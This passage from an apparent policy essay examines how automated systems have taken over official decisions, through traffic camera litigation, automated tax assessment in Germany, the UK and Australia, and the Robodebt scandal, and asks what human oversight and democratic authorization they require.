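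That power to switch the machine off could also undermine the reason for using it. Nobody would trust the machine to keep inflation low if a finance minister could switch it off the day before an election, but citizens would have lost control of it if nobody could. Central banks offer a reasonable compromise, in which a minister cannot overrule an interest rate decision on a whim but the legislature can change the arrangement by passing a law in public. A machine could work under the same rule as long as legislators could tell whether it was doing its job. Rost argues that the analogy with independent agencies fails once they cannot.

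These precedents offer almost no support for putting a machine in an open-ended office. A finance minister decides who pays more tax and which services to cut, often with no agreed goal, so the job fails at least Tucker's first, second and fifth conditions. Human finance ministers don't need to meet those conditions because they answer to an elected parliament or president. A machine finance minister would need the same kind of democratic authorization, which the success of central banks would not provide.

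A narrow mandate can also grow. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought assets on an unprecedented scale and gained new regulatory powers. Rost expects constant pressure to widen the role of a machine that outperformed human institutions at every task. A series of small extensions, each of which seemed reasonable, could then give the machine something like an open-ended office. Tucker would let only the legislature, or an elected executive using powers delegated by law, extend an agency's powers. Each extension would then be a deliberate choice, but politicians could still make that choice repeatedly.

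## Traffic cameras

Few people who receive a pension set by a formula have reason to ask who decided the amount. A traffic camera also applies a fixed rule, but the result is a fine and an accusation of breaking the law. Governments have fined drivers this way for decades, and public reactions have ranged from broad support to arson. These reactions show how people respond when a machine takes over part of an official's job, and what they object to.

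### From the flash to the fine

The Florida Supreme Court described one camera program in detail in 2018, in a case about Luis Torres Jimenez, who had turned right at a red light in the city of Aventura where a sign forbade it. The process worked like this:

1. A sensor linked to the traffic light triggers a camera when a car fails to stop. The camera photographs the car approaching the intersection and again inside it, and records a twelve-second video.
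2. Staff at American Traffic Solutions, a private company, check that the pictures are usable and the license plate is legible. An automated search of state records supplies the name of the car's registered owner.
3. The staff compare the pictures with the city's written guidelines, under which the front tires must still have been behind the painted stop line when the light turned red. They send possible violations to the police, along with anything doubtful.
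4. A police officer studies the pictures and video and clicks "accept" if they show a violation. The click puts the officer's electronic signature and badge number on the notice.
5. The company prints the notice and mails it to the owner.

The first notice is for $158. According to FlaglerLive, a local news site, most people pay it. If the owner does not pay within 60 days, the notice becomes a court citation and the fine rises to $264. An owner who was not driving can avoid the fine by naming the driver in a sworn statement. Anyone else who wants to contest the fine can go to court, as Jimenez did.

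Each month the company passed about 5,000 recordings to the Aventura police and held back about 3,000. Officers approved between 65% and 70% of those they reviewed. If they reviewed all 5,000, they stopped at least 1,500 notices a month, and roughly four in ten of the 8,000 recordings led to a fine. The figures do not include how many of the rejected recordings showed drivers who had broken the law.

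A roadside officer used to watch the light, stop the car, identify the driver, decide between a fine and a warning, and write the ticket. In Aventura, the camera monitors the light and the company sorts the images, but an officer still decides whether a violation took place. The officer who approved Jimenez's citation testified that she applied the same criteria as at the roadside. But nobody looks at the driver. Florida law defines a red-light camera as one that photographs only the rear of the vehicle, so the owner gets the notice no matter who was driving.

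Florida's camera law authorizes traffic enforcement officers to issue citations. Police officers also had to approve camera fines in the Missouri cities of St. Louis and St. Peters. People with less authority may handle other steps. When Florida's highway safety department (FLHSMV) asked local governments in 2018 who reviewed their camera images, the possible answers included civilian employees and the vendor's staff.

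Newer cameras photograph the inside of passing cars through the windshield. In March 2020, after three months of warning letters, New South Wales, in Australia, began using them to fine drivers for holding a phone. It added seat belt offenses in July 2024. Software picks out the pictures that seem to show an offense, and a person checks them before anyone gets a fine. Unlike a speed camera, which measures a quantity, this software has to interpret a picture, and a dark wallet can look much like a phone. Human review can catch such false alarms, but it does much less about offenders the software misses, because the reviewers never see their pictures.

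### Whether cameras prevent crashes

Cochrane's *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* is the most thorough summary of the evidence on speed cameras. It covers 35 studies found in searches up to May 2010. Each had to be a randomized trial, track results over a series of dates before and after the cameras arrived, or compare roads that got cameras with similar roads that did not. All 28 studies that counted crashes found fewer after the cameras went in. Near the cameras, total crashes fell by 8% to 49%, with most studies reporting 14% to 25%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%.

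The reviewers rated the studies as moderate quality at best, and the studies differed too much to combine into a single estimate. The reviewers were confident that cameras help but unsure how much.

Comparison roads matter because cities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. Suppose an intersection averages 8 crashes a year but has 12 in an unlucky year. If the city responds with a camera, crashes will probably fall by about a third the next year even if the camera does nothing. WFTV's *Red light cameras in Orange County issued over 64,000 tickets* (2026) reports, from the program's annual report, that crashes at camera intersections in Orange County, Florida, have fallen 52% since 2013, but this figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. The problem also affects a New York safety advocate's claim in NPR's *Eyes on the road* (2024) that drivers who get one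 speeding ticket are 60% less likely to get a second, since some of them may have been caught on an unusual day.

Later studies mostly support the Cochrane reviewers' findings. WNYC's *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash* mentions US studies in which cameras cut speeding by 70% or more, and one from Maryland in which they reduced the likelihood of serious injury by 39%. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University reported in 2025 that the share of drivers speeding near Toronto schools fell by 45% after the city placed cameras there.

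Red-light cameras have a weaker record. The Week's *Has your state declared war on traffic cameras?* notes that New Jersey, Florida and other states recorded more rear-end collisions after installing them, because drivers braked hard to avoid a ticket. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher studied Houston, where voters got rid of the cameras in a 2010 referendum. They found that side-on collisions then became more common and other kinds less common, with no clear change in the total number of crashes or injuries.

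In July 2026 the US Federal Highway Administration removed speed cameras from its list of proven safety measures. The agency said the change was part of a review to align its recommendations with the Trump administration's priorities, WNYC reports, so the decision is not a sign of new evidence against the cameras.

### Surveys and votes

Polls usually find that most people support traffic cameras. In 2011 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that auto insurers fund, surveyed drivers in 14 large US cities that had used red-light cameras for years, and about two-thirds favored them. Yet voters in nearly a dozen cities rejected red-light cameras that year, according to NPR's *Fed Up Drivers Fight Back Against Traffic Cameras* (2012).

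The difference may arise partly because people who are angry about a ticket are more likely to vote in a local referendum than people who mildly approve of cameras. A survey of cities with long-running programs also leaves out those that had already abolished their cameras, so high support may be why the cameras survived rather than a result of living with them.

Familiarity could still have some effect. When the Insurance Institute polled residents of Washington, DC, in 2012, 87% favored red-light cameras and 76% favored speed cameras, both of which the city had used for about a decade. Only about half favored cameras at stop signs and crosswalks, which were much less familiar. But people may also think running a stop sign is less dangerous than running a red light.

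Support also depends on what the question mentions. In a 2025 survey by the Canadian Automobile Association, 73% of Ontario drivers supported speed cameras in particular places, especially near schools. Support would probably have been lower if the question had covered cameras on any road or mentioned the revenue. People can also support a camera's purpose but resent how a city uses it. Carlos Acosta, who worked for the sheriff's office in Miami-Dade for 27 years, told WNYC that he fully supported protecting children on their way to school. But both of his school-zone tickets came in the middle of the day, when the children were indoors, and he called the cameras "a money grab".

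Elected officials, who see the revenue as well as the complaints, often keep the cameras. Orange County's commissioners voted unanimously in June 2026 to extend their program for ten years (Lindsay, 2026, *Orange County votes unanimously to keep red light cameras for 10 years*). The county's cameras issued more than 64,000 tickets in one year.

### Who was driving?

Some drivers have won in court by challenging the state's inference that they were driving. A photograph of a license plate proves which car ran the light, but not who was driving it.

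The Supreme Court of Missouri considered this gap in three camera cases decided on August 18, 2015. In St. Louis, the company's employees watched the videos, a police officer decided whether there was enough evidence, and the owner received a $100 fine with a photograph of the rear of the car. The ordinance presumed that the owner had been driving unless the owner proved otherwise. According to the court's *Summary of SC94212, Sarah Tupper, et al. v. City of St. Louis* (2015), the judges treated the fine much like a criminal penalty, partly because running a red light puts two points on a driver's license. The city therefore had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt who was driving, and could not make the owner disprove it. The officer's review did not make the ordinance valid, because it did not identify the driver.

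The second case was more about license points than cameras. St. Peters had promised drivers that camera fines would carry no points, but state law requires two points for any moving violation. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Summary of SC94379, City of St. Peters, Missouri v. Bonnie A. Roeder* (2015) explains that the judges struck out the promise, let the city enforce the rest of its ordinance in the future, and released Roeder from her fine because nobody had warned her about points.

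These rulings left Missouri's cities free to use cameras. The City of St. Louis' *Missouri Supreme Court Deems St. Louis Red Light Safety Camera Ordinance Invalid* (2015) notes that the court had suggested using photographs to prove the driver's identity. Few cities seem to have followed the suggestion. The Missouri Department of Transportation surveyed police agencies across the state in 2020 and received 111 responses, in which only one city reported any automated enforcement. Some agencies that did not reply may have had cameras, but the burden of proving who was driving appears to have ended most programs.

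Florida could follow. In March 2026, Steven DeLuca, a county judge in Broward, dismissed a red-light ticket from the city of Sunrise. As WFTV reports, DeLuca called such cases "quasi-criminal" and held that the government must prove the driver's identity beyond a reasonable doubt. Florida law has the cameras photograph only the rear of the car, so they could hardly supply that proof. Fifteen years earlier, DeLuca had rejected a set of due process arguments against the cameras, according to the Associated Press' *Florida Judge* (2011).

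According to Mid Bay News, DeLuca's order applies only to that one ticket. A defense lawyer quoted in News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026) said that enforcement elsewhere would change only if an appeals court upheld the order or a higher court issued a statewide ruling. Get The Coast's *Okaloosa Commissioners ban red light, speed cameras on county roads* reports that the county banned the cameras on its own roads after the order, without waiting for such a ruling, reasoning that they identify a vehicle and not a person.

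By August, lawsuits against Florida's newer cameras in school zones and on school buses had faced dismissals and delays (LaGrone, *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks*, 2026). In November, however, a judge refused to dismiss a suit over how Hillsborough County handles appeals against bus camera tickets (LaGrone, *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed*, 2026).

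Florida once denied most people who ran a red light in a rental car the chance to pay the $158 fine. The notice went to the rental company, which had to name the driver, and the driver generally received the more expensive court citation. Courthouse News reports that a court's final ruling in 2016 found that this violated due process and equal protection.

### Whether anyone can check the reading

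German cameras photograph the driver's face, so German disputes are more often about the measurement. In June 2016 a laser device in Friedrichsthal recorded a man driving 27 km/h over the limit, and the authorities fined him €100. He admitted that he had been driving, but his expert could not check the speed because the device had deleted the distances and times used to calculate it.

The Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes (2019), Saarland's constitutional court, heard three experts on whether the deleted data mattered. The expert from PTB, the national institute that approves such devices, said that PTB had checked this type with 21,121 measurements at its own test sites and that the deleted data would add nothing. The other two replied that tests cannot cover every condition on a real road. They said raw data might reveal interference that nobody had thought of, whereas a later inspection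 would take place under different conditions. The court held that the man's convictions violated his rights to a fair trial and an effective defense, although it had no evidence that the reading was wrong.

Other German courts have not gone as far. In November 2020 the Bundesverfassungsgericht, the Federal Constitutional Court, ruled for a driver who had been unable to see existing raw data. The Bundestag later explained in reply to a petition that the court had criticized how the authorities handled the data, not the law itself. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) declined to hear another driver's complaint about a device that stored no raw data because he had not argued it in enough detail. In 2025 the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW, the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia, rejected a complaint about the same type of device as the one in Friedrichsthal. A driver's right to check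 a machine's reading therefore depends partly on which German state the driver was in.

The Saarland ruling gives legal force to Danaher's worry about opacity, but engineers can fix the problem it identifies. The driver needed a record from which his own expert could recalculate the speed, not an understanding of the software. Both experts who disagreed with PTB thought recalculation was possible even if the manufacturer kept its algorithm secret.

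### The private company and the missing officer

The lawsuit that came closest to enforcing a human-office requirement began with a ticket that the city of Hollywood, Florida, issued to Eric Arem in 2011. Hollywood's cameras worked much like Aventura's. In October 2014 a state appeals court dismissed the ticket, holding that only law enforcement and traffic enforcement officers may decide whom to prosecute. An officer had approved Arem's ticket, but the camera vendor had chosen which cases the officer saw. Local 10's *Ruling puts brakes on red-light cameras in most Fla. cities* (2014) quotes the judges as writing that "for all practical purposes" the vendor decided whom to prosecute.

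This is an objection to substantive erosion, because the officer had kept the power to decide but someone else had in effect used much of it. Two other Florida appeals courts disagreed, and in 2018 the state's Supreme Court sided with them in Jimenez's case. It held that a city's agent may review images for any purpose short of deciding whether there are grounds for a citation. The company had to follow written guidelines, and an officer still weighed the evidence in every case that led to a fine.

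Even the court that ruled for Arem objected to the company's human reviewers, not to a machine, because the reviewers worked for a business in Arizona and held no public office. The judges did not have to say whether a computer program owned by the police would have troubled them more or less.

Courts have also ruled against cameras because they violated privacy or because the wrong body had authorized them. Austria's constitutional court, the VfGH (2019), found violations of the rights to data protection and private life in laws that let authorities store and pass on images from "section control" cameras, which calculate a car's average speed between two points. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, held in 2009 that the police could not base video speed checks on a ministry's decree alone, but Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) accepted photographs taken in speed checks.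 In Florida, cities that had set up red-light cameras under their own ordinances lost in the state supreme court in June 2014. The Daily Signal's *Florida Supreme Court Rules Against Red-Light Cameras* (2014) reports that state law had reserved the subject for the legislature, which did not authorize the cameras until 2010.

The table lists the ten rulings described above in which drivers or other challengers won.

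| Ruling | What decided it | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2009 | No statute behind video checks | Legal authority |
| Florida Supreme Court, 2014 | Cities lacked the power to set up cameras | Legal authority |
| Florida appeals court, 2014 (later rejected) | The vendor chose which cases the officer saw | No official deciding |
| Missouri, 2015 (St. Louis) | Owner had to prove someone else was driving | Fairness |
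| Missouri, 2015 (St. Peters) | City waived license points that state law required | Legal authority |
| Florida, 2016 | Rental drivers could not pay the lower fine | Fairness |
| Saarland, 2019 | Nobody could check the reading | Accuracy |
| Austria, 2019 | Laws let the state store and share images of cars | Privacy |
| Germany, 2020 | Authorities withheld measurement data | Accuracy |
| Broward County, 2026 | Owner had to prove someone else was driving | Fairness |

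The absence of an official decided one of these ten cases, and that reasoning lasted less than four years. The ten are not a random sample, but they include the best-known American and German cases, where such an objection would probably appear.

### When politicians remove the cameras

None of the ten rulings was decided on the issue of money, but that issue has dominated the politics. Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019, though it let cities finish existing contracts. *These 15 States Don't Have Red Light Cameras, Here's Why* (Frank, 2026) lists unconstitutionality, danger to drivers and corruption among the reasons states have given for bans and restrictions. *States Have Mixed Feelings on Speed Cameras* (Ionescu, 2025) counts at least eight states that ban speed cameras and attributes much of the opposition to the belief that they are a "cash grab". But California, Florida, Hawaii,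 Michigan and Minnesota have recently allowed speed cameras, which are now legal in more than two dozen states.

The most violent rejection took place in France, where people burned, smashed and covered speed cameras across the country during the yellow vest protests. The protests began in November 2018 over fuel taxes, and by January 2019 people had disabled nearly 60% of the cameras, according to the interior minister, Christophe Castaner. Many protesters saw the cameras as one more tax. But the government had also lowered the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h in July 2018, so some protesters may have been attacking the new limit rather than the way the state enforced it. The cameras eventually returned, often on taller poles.

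Ontario's reversal was peaceful and more complete. Since 2019, more than 40 municipalities had installed over 700 speed cameras, according to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*. A provincial law passed in the fall of 2025 ended speed camera tickets as of November 14, and Toronto took down all 150 of its cameras. The province promised to replace the cameras with speed bumps, roundabouts and police enforcement, with a fund of C$210 million, according to The Safety Mag's *Municipal speed cameras banned in Ontario*. Hardeep Grewal, a member of the governing party, told RED FM's *Ontario stops issuing speed camera tickets as of November 14, 2025* that cities were using the cameras to raise money. He added that a ticket that arrives weeks later does not stop anyone from speeding at the time.

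Grewal's second point is partly about the lack of an officer who could have pulled the driver over. But *The End of ASE*, from AMCTO, Ontario's association of municipal managers, points out that the law did not ban red-light cameras. If the province's government had thought that only a human should catch traffic offenders, it would have banned those too.

The revenue objection is about the people who run the cameras. A city that needs money has a reason to put cameras where they will catch many drivers, whether or not the spot is dangerous, and so does a vendor whose pay depends on tickets. The town of Orange Park, Florida, collected more than $2 million in fines in one year. This is another case of capture, which an institution can reduce. California, for example, requires cities to spend any money their speed cameras raise on safety improvements to the same streets. KQED's *As Traffic Fatalities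 Rise, More Cities and States Consider Automated Speed Cameras* reports another criticism, that fines can be unfair because a penalty that annoys a wealthy driver may be a serious burden for a poor one.

### How much people mind the missing human

Some drivers object to being caught by a machine. After Jimenez lost, a critic told Hwang (2018), "It should be a cop seeing you", arguing that the law entitles people to face their accuser and that a camera is only a machine. This argument has rarely won in court, and it was not the main public reason for the bans in Ontario and elsewhere.

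Few objections to the lack of a human have succeeded. This could mean that people don't care whether a human is involved, but it could also mean that one usually was. In both Florida and Missouri an official approved each fine, so the courts there never had to decide whether a camera could issue one by itself. Legislators may have required that approval because they expected the public to demand it.

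Cameras are also an easy case. The rule is public and set in advance, an instrument can measure the act, and a mistake usually costs the driver a modest sum. Florida lowers the stakes further. According to the law firm WSH Law, running a red light there puts points on a driver's license if an officer catches it but not if a camera records it, and an appeals court has upheld the difference. In Missouri, where points were mandatory, judges demanded the same proof as in a criminal trial. Drivers might reasonably accept a $158 fine from a process they would not trust to impose a prison sentence.

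Even traffic law requires some judgment. Florida forbids camera fines for right turns on red if the driver turned "in a careful and prudent manner" where such turns are legal. No sensor measures prudence, so someone has to watch the video and decide. An AI system might learn to decide as consistently as the police do, but unlike a speed camera, it would be exercising a small part of an officer's discretion.

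## Automated tax assessment

In Florida and Missouri, an official still approved every camera fine. Tax authorities go further by sending bills and penalties that no official has seen. Some parliaments have changed the law to allow this, which is a clear case of formal erosion.

### A German tax return

Germany changed its law in 2017. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, which Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung* reproduces, lets tax offices assess, correct or cancel a tax entirely by computer. They may rely on what the taxpayer has told them and on information they already hold, unless something gives them reason to have an official handle the case. An employee's return might go through these steps:

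1. Her employer reports her wages to the tax office, along with the €7,200 in tax that it withheld during the year. Her health insurer reports her contributions.
2. She files her return online and claims €600 for a training course.
3. Software compares her figures with the reported ones and applies a set of risk rules. A mismatch or an unusually large deduction would send the return to an official.
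4. Nothing stands out, so the computer calculates her tax as €6,700 and issues a notice with a refund of €500.
5. She has a month to object. If she does, the tax office has to examine the case again, and if she is still dissatisfied she can go to a tax court.

She could also have asked for an official at the second step. The return has a free-text field, and under the Fiscal Code an entry there is a reason for an official to handle the return.

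The Code also sets conditions for the risk system. Officials must check whatever it flags and be able to select any other return for checking, and the system must pick enough returns at random for a full check. Brandt explains in a statement in the Bundestag's archive that the Federal Constitutional Court does not accept general rules that exclude or limit the checking of tax facts, because taxpayers have a right to equal treatment. If the software never flagged a claim for a training course under €1,000, dishonest taxpayers would soon learn to invent such courses. For the same reason, the Code forbids tax offices to publish details of the risk rules that would help people evade them, so taxpayers cannot find out exactly why an official looked at their return.

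Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general rule, bars full automation of decisions that involve discretion or judgments the courts would defer to. Tax offices follow a separate rule in their own code, but an income tax assessment would largely satisfy section 35a anyway, because the law fixes the tax and an official who thought the amount too harsh could not simply assess less. *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner, 2023) examines both rules alongside a third, for social benefits, which requires authorities to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss.

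### The United Kingdom's missing officers

The United Kingdom automated some of its tax officers' work before it updated the law to reflect the change. The Taxes Management Act 1970, written when tax offices worked on paper, assigns certain tasks to "an officer of the Board". For example, an officer gives people notice that they must file a return, and an authorized officer may set some penalties at whatever amount is correct "in his opinion". By the 2010s, computers at HMRC, the tax authority, were issuing these notices and penalties automatically. Taxpayers who had missed a deadline began to ask which officer had acted.

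Some taxpayers won their challenges to automated penalties. *Computer not permitted to issue penalties* describes a 2017 case in which a tribunal held that a "flesh and blood" officer had to make the decision to penalize the company Khan Properties, although a computer could then carry it out. The tribunal also thought the notice should name the officer so that the company would know where to send an appeal.

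The following year, the company Expion Silverstone appealed against penalties of £250, £500 and £1,000 for three late returns. The judge told HMRC to name the officer who had decided on them. After more than two months, HMRC replied that its computers had issued the penalties automatically, so it could not name an officer. In *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), the First-tier Tribunal concluded that no "real life officer" had made the decision, and it canceled all three penalties. On the same day, in *Smith v Revenue and Customs* (2018), the tribunal canceled another taxpayer's penalty because HMRC had no evidence that an officer had told him to file a return.

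A higher tribunal was less strict in 2019. It held that HMRC did not have to identify an officer on the notice, but did have to show that the notice was issued under an officer's authority. Even this requirement could have been expensive to meet if thousands of taxpayers had demanded proof.

### Section 103

On October 31, 2019, the Treasury minister Jesse Norman (2019) announced a law to put HMRC's past and future use of automation "beyond doubt". HMRC's *Automated Decisions* (2019) gave the practical reason that individual decisions on routine matters would be impractical, costly or unnecessary.

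The result was section 103 of the Finance Act 2020. It lets HMRC do anything that a tax officer could do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same effect as if an officer had done it. The section is "treated as always having been in force", but taxpayers who had won on this point before March 11, 2020, kept their wins unless an appeal had overturned them. HMRC's note had proposed the change for a short list of functions, but the section covers every function that tax law gives an officer and includes the list only as examples.

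Tax specialists criticised the measure. Tax Journal's *Retrospective law change on automated processes* (2019) rejected the official description of it as a "technical clarification" and said that the government was changing the law retrospectively. A critic quoted in Tax Journal's *HMRC to put beyond doubt legality of automated notices* objected that people in the middle of a lawsuit would be denied the judge's decision. ICAS, Scotland's institute of chartered accountants, wanted a modern replacement for the 1970 Act, and its *Ensuring HMRC's automated processes are valid* (2019) called the proposal an "unsatisfactory sticking plaster".

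Members of Parliament were much less troubled. In the committee debate on June 18, 2020, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC: exercise of officer functions* (2020), Norman said the clause would protect over £100 billion in tax that HMRC had already collected. Wes Streeting, for the Labour opposition, called it "patently absurd" that taxpayers could take HMRC to court because a computer had sent a notice. He also quoted two tax lawyers who saw the need for a human to decide to use HMRC's more serious powers as an important safeguard, and he shared their concern "up to a point". Alison Thewliss of the Scottish National Party worried about discretionary decisions, and about businesses that might hear "computer says no" and have nobody to turn to.

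Norman replied that a society under the rule of law wants as little personal discretion as possible. He also distinguished between automating the exercise of a decision and giving a machine the capacity to decide. The committee then approved the clause without a recorded vote.

The courts have since had to decide how far section 103 goes. Peter Marano did not file a return for 2012–13, and in 2017 HMRC assessed him for £5.7 million in tax and added a penalty of £574,422. He challenged HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved. HMRC produced little more than computer records, which the Upper Tribunal found did not even establish whose computers had produced the notices. Marano would have won under the old rule, but in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that section 103 had removed the need to prove an officer's involvement. It was enough that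 the notices came from HMRC, which Marano did not dispute.

Some lawyers had read the section more broadly, including Travers Smith, whose *Section 103* (2020) took it as permission for HMRC to use AI. The Court of Appeal said that this was not the section's purpose, noting that both sides agreed HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves. The court did not decide whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. HMRC says its AI does not replace human judgment, according to Tax Journal's *HMRC update privacy notice*. British law therefore no longer requires an officer for each notice, but it has not clearly accepted a machine that sets its own criteria.

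### Whether a decision needs a mind

An Australian court examined more closely what counts as a decision. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. He asked the office to cancel the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, spoke to him, typed some details into a template and had the system send a letter without reading it himself. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time.

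The office later said that Pintarich still owed most of the interest. Celantano testified that the sentence about interest should not have been included, and that he had not decided whether to cancel the interest because he thought he lacked the authority. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that the office had already used its discretion in his favor and could not use it again.

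In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. The majority accepted that Pintarich's reading of the letter was natural and that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up would not happen often.

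Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the test should be whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the outside world would see the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, and a typist's error had reversed its meaning before he signed it unread, nobody would deny that he had made a decision. Kerr feared that agencies could disown any letter by pointing to what an official had privately intended. He also thought the majority's definition was going out of date, because government departments already relied on computers for bulk decisions. The legal idea of a decision, he wrote, "cannot be static".

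Kerr seems to have the better argument about Pintarich's letter. The rule that a decision needs a mind let the tax office escape the consequences of its own machine's mistake, even though such a rule sounds like protection against machines. A senior tax official called the office's refusal to cancel the interest "a bad look", and *'It is a bad look'* takes its title from those words. The majority's approach nevertheless stands. The High Court refused to hear an appeal, according to *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018).

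The case did not settle whether a fully automated system can make a decision, because a human had started the process. Parliament can avoid the question by legislating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) counts 46 such provisions in Australian statutes as of 2024. Legislators added them one at a time, often without safeguards.

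### Robodebt

Australia also had the best-known failure of automated administration, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It concerned welfare benefits but relied on tax records. From 2015 the government used it to find people who had been overpaid. Staff had previously followed up mismatches between tax and benefit records, often by asking employers for details. Under Robodebt the computer flagged a mismatch and the recipient had to explain it, sometimes years later. If the recipient did not reply or could no longer find the payslips, the software generally spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, which could be a whole year.

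This was a serious error because entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. For example, a simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$400 in that fortnight. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly claims the full benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. She owes nothing because she claimed only while she was out of work.

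Her income for the year is A$26,000. The software divides it by 26 and assumes she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. That income would have cut her benefit by half of A$600, or A$300 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$3,900 that she does not owe. The calculation would have been right only if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, which is least likely for people who move in and out of work.

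In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Australian government conceded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

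A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. It also found that the proposal put to cabinet did not mention the need for new legislation. Officials later misled the ombudsman investigating complaints. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt claims.

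The software worked as intended, so better programming would not have made the scheme lawful. Officials and ministers chose an unlawful rule and kept using it after warnings. But automation let them apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the staff who might have noticed that a particular debt made no sense.

### Reform since the royal commission

The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them, but three years later Australia had neither. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024 and early 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government again listed a framework among its AI safety priorities in July 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on September 7. It would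 require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to *No more Robodebt* (The Medical Republic, 2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards.

Meanwhile, a 2026 government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support, would let the scheme's chief executive arrange for computers to take administrative decisions. As introduced, it expressly covered decisions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a "state of mind". Brennan and colleagues know of no precedent for this in Australian law. The wording would get around the majority's reasoning in Pintarich's case, because a statute would attribute to the machine the state of mind it lacked.

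The government describes the power more modestly. The Australian Government's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026) mentions tasks such as processing claims and payments. It also explains an amendment requiring the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Some later amendments seem to respond to Robodebt. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes amendments that would require the agency to tell people why they owed a debt, give them 28 days to respond and explain any decision to recover it.

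### Why so few people noticed

Robodebt became a national scandal, but the legal changes that removed officials from tax decisions mostly interested specialists. One likely reason is that nothing visible changed. HMRC's computers had been sending notices for years, and a taxpayer who received one could not tell whether an officer had been involved. The people who objected were also unlikely to win much public sympathy, since most had missed a deadline and one had a tax bill of £5.7 million. The lack of protest therefore shows that people tolerated automated tax notices, but it is weak evidence that they had considered the question and approved.

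It probably helped that the decisions followed fixed rules. However, an authority can create such rules even where the law gives an official a choice. In Expion Silverstone's case, the statute let the officer decide the initial penalty, up to £3,000. HMRC had replaced that judgment with a scale of £250, £500 and £1,000 before any question of automation reached the tribunal. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* describes a wider pattern in which discretion moves from the officials who handle cases into the software. A law that bars machines only from discretionary decisions may therefore offer less protection than it appears to.

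Some would drop the bar on automated decisions altogether. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* argues that human officials tend to decide similar cases inconsistently, and that this may sometimes be worse than machines' tendency to miss differences between cases. It expects the legal presumption against handing decisions to machines to look outdated soon, and recommends that the law focus on how governments test and buy their systems. Robodebt is a reason for caution, because its rule involved no discretion and treated different cases alike on an enormous scale. A fixed rule is safe to automate only if it is lawful and its inputs are accurate.

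The right to appeal to a human matters too, but Robodebt's victims had that right. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to the tribunal's higher division, from which the question could have gone to a court. It kept using averaging on everyone else for more than two years. Most people never appealed, and many paid because they assumed the computer was right.

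## Why better statistical prediction has not replaced officials' discretion

Income tax depends on what someone earned last year, so an official can check a computer's answer against payslips, but a judge setting bail has to predict what a person will do. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple formulas usually make such predictions at least as well as experts. Many American courts now use these formulas, but judges still have the final say and often overrule them.

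### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how patients, students and prisoners would turn out. In the clinical method, an expert studies the case and forms a judgment, while the actuarial method applies a fixed statistical rule to recorded facts about the case. For example, a parole board could give a prisoner one point for each earlier conviction and another for being under 25, then look up what share of past prisoners with the same total had reoffended. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that had tried both methods. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

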